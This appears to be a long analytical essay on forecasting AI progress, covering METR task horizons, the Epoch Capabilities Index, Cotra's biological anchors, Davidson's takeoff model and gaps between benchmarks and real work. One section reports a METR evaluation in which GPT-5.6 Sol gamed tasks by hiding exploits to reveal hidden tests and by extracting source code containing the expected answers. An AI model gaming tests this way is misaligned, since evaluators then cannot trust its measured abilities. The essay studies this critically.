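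*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, makes the more modest claim in its title. It also argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. But it estimates that this changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, which is roughly how long horizons take to grow tenfold if they double every four months.

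### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not rely on a single set of tasks. It can place different benchmarks on one scale because some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose that model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The expected score is σ(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A's capability is therefore 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 3.6 units apart. Model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability therefore equals that benchmark's difficulty, and its expected score on the easy one is about 97%.

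Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to place the benchmarks on a common scale. The calculation didn't use release dates, so it didn't assume the roughly linear rise in capability over time that they found.

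On the paper's scale, which differs from the published index's, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend for three years gave a score of about 4.4 for October 2028. The capability scores track the logarithm of METR's task horizon fairly closely, so the forecast translates to a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

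The ends of that interval match the paper's conversion formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the natural unit for a measure of human labour, the central figure is about 71 weeks and the interval runs from 11 to 126. The interval is also too narrow. Its ends differ by a factor of about 11.5, which is almost exactly what uncertainty in the slope alone produces over three years. That leaves no room for future shocks or a trend break, though the paper does warn that slower growth in computing power, or AI systems that speed up AI research, could change the trend.

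They also tested the method on past data, and write that a forecaster who extended the frontier trend at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, because it falls just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after that autumn was a reasoning model.

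The size of the error depends on which models the trend line includes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. If the frontier had grown from there at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the period before April 2024, it would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with 2.65. That forecast would have been too low by seven or eight months of progress at the later, faster rate. A line that included the models of mid-2024 would have been steeper and missed by less.

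The April date comes from a separate analysis that fitted two straight segments to the frontier, with their meeting point estimated from the data. In the best fit, capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of the paper's threshold for declaring an acceleration, which was a factor of 2.

They also ran the detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it found a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. This is much quicker than the waits of several years in the last section, but the simulated capabilities follow straight segments, which makes a bend easier to see. The detector also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration, an alarm should raise her probability only to about 40%, even if the detector never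 misses one.

The better reason to believe in the 2024 acceleration is that task horizons show it too. Kwa and colleagues found signs that their doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. The two measures use different tests, but largely the same models. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, but its estimated start is several months before their release. That estimate may be off by several months because there are so few frontier models on either side of it.

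### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

An S-shaped curve keeps the forecast for a single benchmark between 0 and 100%, but the spread of difficulty among the questions justifies it more directly. Usually a few questions are easy, most are somewhere in the middle and a few are very hard. As models improve steadily, their scores therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The quantity log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) from the last section, called the logit, turns this curve back into a straight line. Each step of a given size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. When the score *p* is small, the odds are nearly equal to the score, so steady progress looks like exponential growth. When *p* is close to 1, the failure rate shrinks exponentially.

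Measuring progress in percentage points therefore understates it when scores are low. Going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 on the logit scale, about nine times the gain of 0.08 from 50% to 52%. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 13% in a year, it gains about 2 logits. A forecaster who adds another 11 points expects 24% the next year, while one who adds 2 logits each year expects 53%, then 89%, then 98%.

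The slope is hardest to estimate at the bottom of the curve, where it matters most. On a benchmark of 50 problems, a score of 2% means one solved problem, and one more lucky solve doubles it. Ho and colleagues similarly found that their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. A forecaster also has to adjust the curve's upper and lower limits, because faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

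In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared methods that predict a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date with methods that first predict a general measure of capability and then use it to predict the score. They backtested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. For the forecast itself, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, a chess-style score based on which of two answers people prefer, and then used the rating to predict the benchmark score.

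In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected 54% from general-purpose agents with simple tools and prompts around the model, and 87% from the best agents. Both forecasts are for the same date, so the 33-point gap (1.7 logits) comes from the kind of agent. Anyone scoring such a forecast needs to know which kind produced the result. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer while answering.

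### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and experienced forecaster who now works at METR, used these trends in a forecast published in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the longest 50% task horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. However, she doubted that METR would be able to measure a horizon that long.

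Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite. She later explained in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. She raised this only slightly, to 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up. The 108.9-day doubling time for models since 2024, on the same suite, implies about 62 hours by then, well above her 80th percentile.

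Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year lasted about seven weeks. By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally. She was more impressed that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person over 8 hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if it could be measured. Starting from 12 hours in early February, a doubling time of 196.5 days gives 38 hours by the end of December, and a doubling time of 88.6 days gives 157. She had therefore moved most of the way from the slower trend to the faster one because of a single model.

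Cotra also gave a reason to doubt that any constant doubling time would hold. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a project that would take one person several months can usually be broken into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents can do the pieces and keep good enough records, they may be able to do projects of almost any length, and the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. She expects this to work only in part, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take a person two months.

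Her other capability forecast relied more on extending a trend. The top ECI score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. An ECI score of 169 implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, a set of difficult mathematics problems. She expected closer to 80%, because she thought progress would slow near the ceiling.

The errors do not always go in the same direction. In December 2024 Cotra forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and nearly all of her forecasts were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she submitted her forecast, when OpenAI announced o3. That is a gain of 2.7 on the logit scale in one step, starting from a score near zero, where a trend is hardest to estimate.

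Cotra's January list also contained ten tasks with no trend to extrapolate. She gave five of them about an 80% chance each of being achievable by AI systems by the end of 2026, and the other five about 20% each. In August, she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026) with help from two AI models. Among the likelier tasks, AI systems had already completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Among the less likely ones, she thought they had practically met her standard for publishable mathematics, though perhaps not for writing the paper. Planning a 100-guest wedding was still far off.

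Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Scoring a forecast early biases the result in that direction, because by August a task can have been achieved early but can't have missed a December deadline. Cotra pointed out another bias, which is that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI systems as well.

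## Benchmark measures and performance on real work

Benchmarks have the same bias that Cotra noticed in her own list, because they also consist of tasks that are easy to specify. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how much useful work AI systems will do.

The newest task horizons roughly match the earlier trends. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. From that starting point, the slow trend in the previous section gives about 25 hours by September, and the fast trend gives about 60. A 40-hour week is between the two, though the GPT-6 Astra figure comes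 from a different set of tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that requires judgment, and the models did much worse. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models fail every attempt at some kind of work, forecasters can't plot a task horizon for it or extend a trend.

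### Costa's audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast capability milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. His record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the model) and 27 are closed. He chose the systems partly to suit his planned analysis, so his percentages describe only this record, not AI evaluation in general.

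Only seven of the 62 systems have both a METR task horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. All the open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a task horizon. Among the closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 of those lack a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Forecasting the horizon from computing power therefore requires fitting the relationship to seven systems, none from 2026, and assuming that it still holds. A trend based on release dates avoids this problem, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if computing power grew more slowly.

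Costa also compared METR's original and revised task suites, using seven systems with a horizon on both. He regressed the base-2 logarithm of the revised horizon on that of the original and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same number. The estimated slope means that a doubling on the original suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the revised one, and a 32-fold increase to a 65-fold increase.

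Doubling times shrink by the same factor. METR's old figure of 108.9 days for models since 2024 becomes about 90 days, close to the 88.6 days that METR found with the new suite. The change of tasks can therefore explain nearly all of the difference between METR's two figures. If a forecaster extrapolates from Opus 4.5 to a horizon of one working month, switching from 108.9 to 90 days brings the predicted date forward by three months, even though AI progress hasn't changed. Across Costa's interval, the shift ranges from 11 days to five months. Seven systems are too few to narrow this range, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%.

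METR's task-horizon programme supplied 52 (73.2%) of the 71 substantive quantitative events in the record, which are mostly benchmark results. Those 52 are not all separate observations, because the record holds both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all of them. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Forecasters who derive their dates from METR's tasks share any bias in those tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

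### Three horizons for one model

METR's revised suite soon became too easy for the best models, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in a progress report for February. Four months later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

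| Treatment of cheating attempts | Task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small change in wording could change the measured horizon.

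The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Forecasters could cite this one evaluation to support forecasts of 12, 70 or 300 hours. METR called none of the values robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. Because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement can't be used to test the trend.

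### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, thinks benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI systems do in practice. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares those trends with data OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on how often AI agents succeed at tasks inside the two companies. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its rough conversion into task horizons are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

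The benchmark side of this comparison looks reasonable. The 80% success horizon is usually a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours.

The figure for real work needs more care because Naam raised OpenAI's number to allow for tasks that failed because of ambiguous instructions, an impossible task or a broken tool. Success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) provide a rough check. On tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

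Under the S-shaped curve that METR uses, the logit of the success rate falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, the logit in October was −0.16 at the first and −0.62 at the second. Extending the line in both months gives these values:

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
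| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, but the agreement with Naam is partly luck. The line passes through only two points, and 16 minutes is far below both. If the October rate on the shorter tasks had been 45% instead of 46%, the estimate would have been 12 minutes, and at 47% it would have been 21 minutes.

Naam's adjustment would narrow the gap in the same data, but even a generous one doesn't come close to removing it. If a tenth of the tasks failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, dividing both October rates by 0.9 raises the 80% horizon to 26 minutes. If a fifth did, the horizon is 44 minutes, and the benchmark-based estimate is still 12 times as long.

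The gap is smaller at 50% success, where the time horizon is 2.2 hours at OpenAI and about 40 hours on METR's new suite, a factor of 18. One reason is that success at OpenAI depends on much besides task length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of this variation may be due to length, but if agents are bad at some kinds of work even when the task is short, their overall success rate reaches 80% only for very short tasks.

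An agent can be useful even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. If it has a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour task, and checking the result takes half an hour, a researcher who tries the agent before doing the task themselves saves almost an hour on average. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and checking can take a long time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

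It is hard to judge whether a milestone has been met if it doesn't specify a success rate. In an earlier report with the same title, on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern by that month. The company meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is easy to believe if "can carry out" means sometimes, and on well-chosen tasks, but the October figures make it doubtful if the phrase means at least half the time, since agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

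### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap comes from METR's use of newcomers to set its human times. Suppose a bug takes a skilled newcomer three hours to fix and the engineer who maintains the code 20 minutes. An agent that fixes it has completed a three-hour task on METR's scale but a 20-minute task on the maintainer's. Naam acknowledges that experts in a particular field were often much faster than METR's baseline workers, by an estimated factor of up to 10. He writes that METR knew this and that AI 2027 had also warned of a possible gap. Dividing by 10 would leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, but the remaining gaps are probably larger because 10 is the top of the range.

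METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes, besides automatic scoring, the absence of other agents, loose limits on resources and the small number of tasks in which a single mistake has serious consequences. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal may change along the way. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if the benchmark overstates AI's abilities by a constant factor, because the forecast dates would then only need to be moved later.

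A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. A factor of 41 would take a little over 21 months, and the factor of 3.3 that remains after a full correction for expertise would take about seven months. These delays matter for next year's plans but hardly affect a forecast for 2040.

However, the calculation holds only if the horizon on real work also doubles every four months. A 33-fold increase takes 25 months if the doubling time is five months, and eight years if it is 19 months.

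### Is the gap constant or widening?

Naam says the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is widening. He finds that between June and October the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Google's data cover only one period, so the evidence that the gap is widening comes from a few months at one company.

The rough calculation from OpenAI's two published rates weakly supports the same conclusion. It gives a doubling time of five months at 50% success, which is close to METR's. The 19-month doubling time at 80% success is unreliable, because changing a single October rate by one percentage point would turn it into either ten months or no growth.

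iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers assign equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 45%. If a better model succeeds at 80% and 30%, but researchers trust it more and make four fifths of its tasks hard, the overall rate falls to 40%, even though the model is better at both kinds of task. The success rate can also overstate improvement, if researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop assigning them.

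The pace of a whole company's research is another possible check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers little weight because employees had put little thought into them and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's own estimate has a familiar weakness, since the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

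A better test would follow the base-2 logarithm of the gap over time. If the benchmark horizon doubles every *b* months and the horizon on real work every *r* months, this logarithm grows by

1/*b* − 1/*r*

each month, which is zero if the gap is constant. With *b* = 4 and *r* = 5, a 33-fold gap becomes 50-fold after a year. With *r* = 19, it becomes about 170-fold. Another year of good data could probably distinguish a 170-fold gap from a constant one, but measurement error could easily hide a rise from 33 to 50.

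For that, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of its internal tasks and run each new model on all of them, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't affect the result. The sample would need many tasks of under an hour, to measure the 80% horizon directly instead of extrapolating it. Timing the company's own staff on some of METR's tasks would show how much of the gap comes from expertise. The company would also have to add new tasks as the work changed, and run some older models on them to keep the old and new results on the same scale.

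## Models that derive long-range dates from compute and automation

Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in task horizons to estimate when AI systems are likely to complete month-long software tasks, but not when they will transform the economy, because nobody knows what task horizon that would require. Those who look decades ahead have therefore mostly started from the causes of progress, above all the computing power used in training. They estimate how much computing power a sufficiently capable system would need and how quickly the supply is growing, then calculate when the supply will be large enough.

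### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is the one Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

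The model works in four steps:

1. Put a probability distribution on *R*, the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Forecast how fast companies will increase spending on their largest training runs, and how fast the computation that a dollar buys will grow. Multiplying the two gives the growth in real compute.
3. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for the same result. Multiplying real compute by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute.
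4. For each year, add up the probability of all values of *R* below the effective compute available. The total is the probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI by then.

If effective compute starts at *E* and grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait for a given *R* is

years = log(*R*/*E*) / log(*g*).

The first step is the hardest. Cotra considered six hypotheses about *R*, each based on a comparison with biology, and gave most weight to a family of three. These assume that a transformative model would run on about as much computation as a human brain, which she put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She raised this to 10¹⁶ to allow for the cruder design of artificial networks. Existing networks perform a fairly stable number of operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), so 10¹⁶ FLOP per second suggested about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly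 fewer than the brain has synapses. She then calculated

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α,

where *F* is the FLOP per second of experience, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs. *H* is the number of seconds of experience in each example, or roughly how long the model has to act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did.

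*H* was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write plausible English gets a signal with almost every word, but one signal might take years if the model had to learn long-term planning the way humans acquired it through evolution. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. Because *H* multiplies everything else, her median for *R* ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on *H*. Even the low figure is equivalent to running the model for 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years.

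One of the other hypotheses bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome. The rest base the total computation on what a brain performs in a lifetime or what evolution required. According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the biological hypotheses and assigned 10% to the possibility that all of them greatly underestimate the computation required.

The results were a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives rounder figures of about 15% by 2036 and a median of around 2050.

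Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the model useful for roughly bounding the date. That reading is reasonable, given that the median for *R* spans seven orders of magnitude.

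### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, people do all the research until transformative AI arrives. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version in which AI systems take over some of that work earlier. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money and labour go into research, instead of following a fixed curve. For software, each doubling of research input produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. AI adds to the labour and so helps improve the next generation of AI, which can do more of the research.

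The feedback from automating AI research comes late, as a simple case shows. If AI does 20% of the research tasks almost instantly, researchers need only 80% of the time they needed before, so progress is 1.25 times as fast. Automating 50% of the tasks makes progress twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Davidson guessed a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.8 times by the time AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value.

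He also guessed that training AI to do all those tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. His interactive model's default settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes ten years. In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to all of the tasks by a factor of about 2.5, to roughly four years.

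The median date moved from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on both models. The faster final stretch would account for about six of those ten years. Much of the rest presumably comes from investment, which in Davidson's model grows faster as the economic value of AI becomes obvious.

### How the inputs turned out

Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with figures from Epoch AI. Those figures combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections of what companies plan to do next, so the comparison is partly between old forecasts and new ones.

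According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%, or threefold. Epoch's figures, which include 3.6-fold annual growth in real compute, give total growth of 10.7-fold a year. With 30% algorithmic progress, the total would be 3.6 × 1.3, or 4.7-fold.

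Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, which is within Cotra's range and 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow that much from 2020.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| Epoch's real compute, algorithms improving 68% a year | 6.0-fold | 15 | 2035 |
| Epoch's real compute, algorithms improving 30% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
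| Default settings of Davidson's model | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |

The error in algorithmic progress alone delays the date by six years. But the last row suggests that the estimate of real compute growth was also too low. If algorithms improve 30% a year, total growth of 2.5-fold a year implies that real compute grows only 1.9-fold, about half of Epoch's figure. Starting from that row, correcting only the algorithmic estimate cuts the wait to 16 years, and correcting only real compute cuts it to 18, so algorithmic progress was the slightly larger error. Yearly growth rates that each look nearly right can multiply to a total that is far too low.

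The second row is based on a study by Hernandez and Brown, the main one available to Cotra. They retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark, which they can work on directly, than on the abilities needed for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

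Cotra's adjustment accounts for two to three of the six years, and the study itself for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. If so, she adjusted in the wrong direction.

One commenter on the post suggested instead that social pressure may have largely fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that she would have adjusted some other number if she had expected faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had little freedom, because hers was the only usable study at the time. The commenter pointed out that she later listed about five reasons for an earlier date, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress.

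The evidence in Cotra's own report mostly supports Alexander on the narrower question. Besides the AlexNet study, she cited halving times of about 13 months for linear programming software and 13 to 36 months for a set of older problems. Even a 13-month halving time is an improvement of only 90% a year, and nothing she cited would have led her to 200%. The evidence doesn't show whether she would have changed another parameter if she had used 200%.

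Epoch's threefold estimate isn't certain either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* repeats it and attributes the savings to better training techniques and data, but it comes from the same organisation, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure than chips or dollars, because researchers have to decide which old and new models count as equally capable.

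### Starting from what AI can already do

Davidson's framework also allows *R* to be estimated from current AI systems instead of the brain. He guessed that going from 1% to 20% of cognitive tasks takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes a further 10,000-fold. If a system trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP can already do 1% of the tasks, full automation needs 10³³ FLOP, compared with his median estimate of 10³⁶ from biology. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the lower figure brings the date forward by about three years. This method still requires a judgment about whether current systems can do 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the tasks.

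The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, similarly uses measurements of current systems. Its model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), forecasts milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task).

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first major milestone, the automated coder, as an AI system such that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company will probably never face that choice, so scoring the forecast will require judgement.

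The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to train an automated coder. At first, this estimate was based only on METR's task horizon. The forecaster picks the horizon that an automated coder would need, then extends the relationship between effective compute and task horizon to that point. Lifland and colleagues see two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows which horizon to pick, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute or faster.

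That second disagreement has an enormous effect on the date. Suppose that the task horizon is now 12 hours, that the next doubling takes four months, and that each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

4 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months,

or simply 4*n* months if *r* is 1. Ten doublings bring the horizon to about six years of full-time work, and twenty bring it to about 6,300 years.

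| Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 64 months | 229 months |
| As long as the last | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10% less than the last | 26 months | 35 months |

The horizon an automated coder needs matters a great deal in the first row, where the second ten doublings take nearly 14 years, but hardly matters in the last row, where the horizon would reach any finite length within 40 months. The AI Futures Model applies the same idea to effective compute instead of months, which is equivalent while effective compute grows steadily. The blogger titotal had criticised an earlier version of the model, and a reader who responded to titotal tried the newer one and also found this parameter crucial.

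Some arguments support a value of *r* below 1, such as Cotra's point that agents could split long projects into pieces. But the record contains too few doublings, with too much measurement error, to distinguish an *r* of 0.9 from an *r* of 1.

### Coding uplift and revenue

Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the compute needed. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They also give a simplified version that leaves out effective compute. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

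*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
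| 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |

This method is less sensitive to the choice of endpoint than the task-horizon method is. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about four months. The starting uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considered this too low because developers who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average estimate of the uplift was 4.

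Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for how fast uplift grows. Employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues use a longer doubling time of about 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers, who think growth is slower.

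They acknowledge that employees probably overestimate the uplift, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the bias is increasing. That holds only if employees exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. If they instead exaggerate the uplift itself by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 doubled every 1.2 months rather than every two. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth rate.

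The third method uses the revenue of AI companies. Revenue is easier to observe than how much faster engineers are working, but a forecaster still has to decide how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

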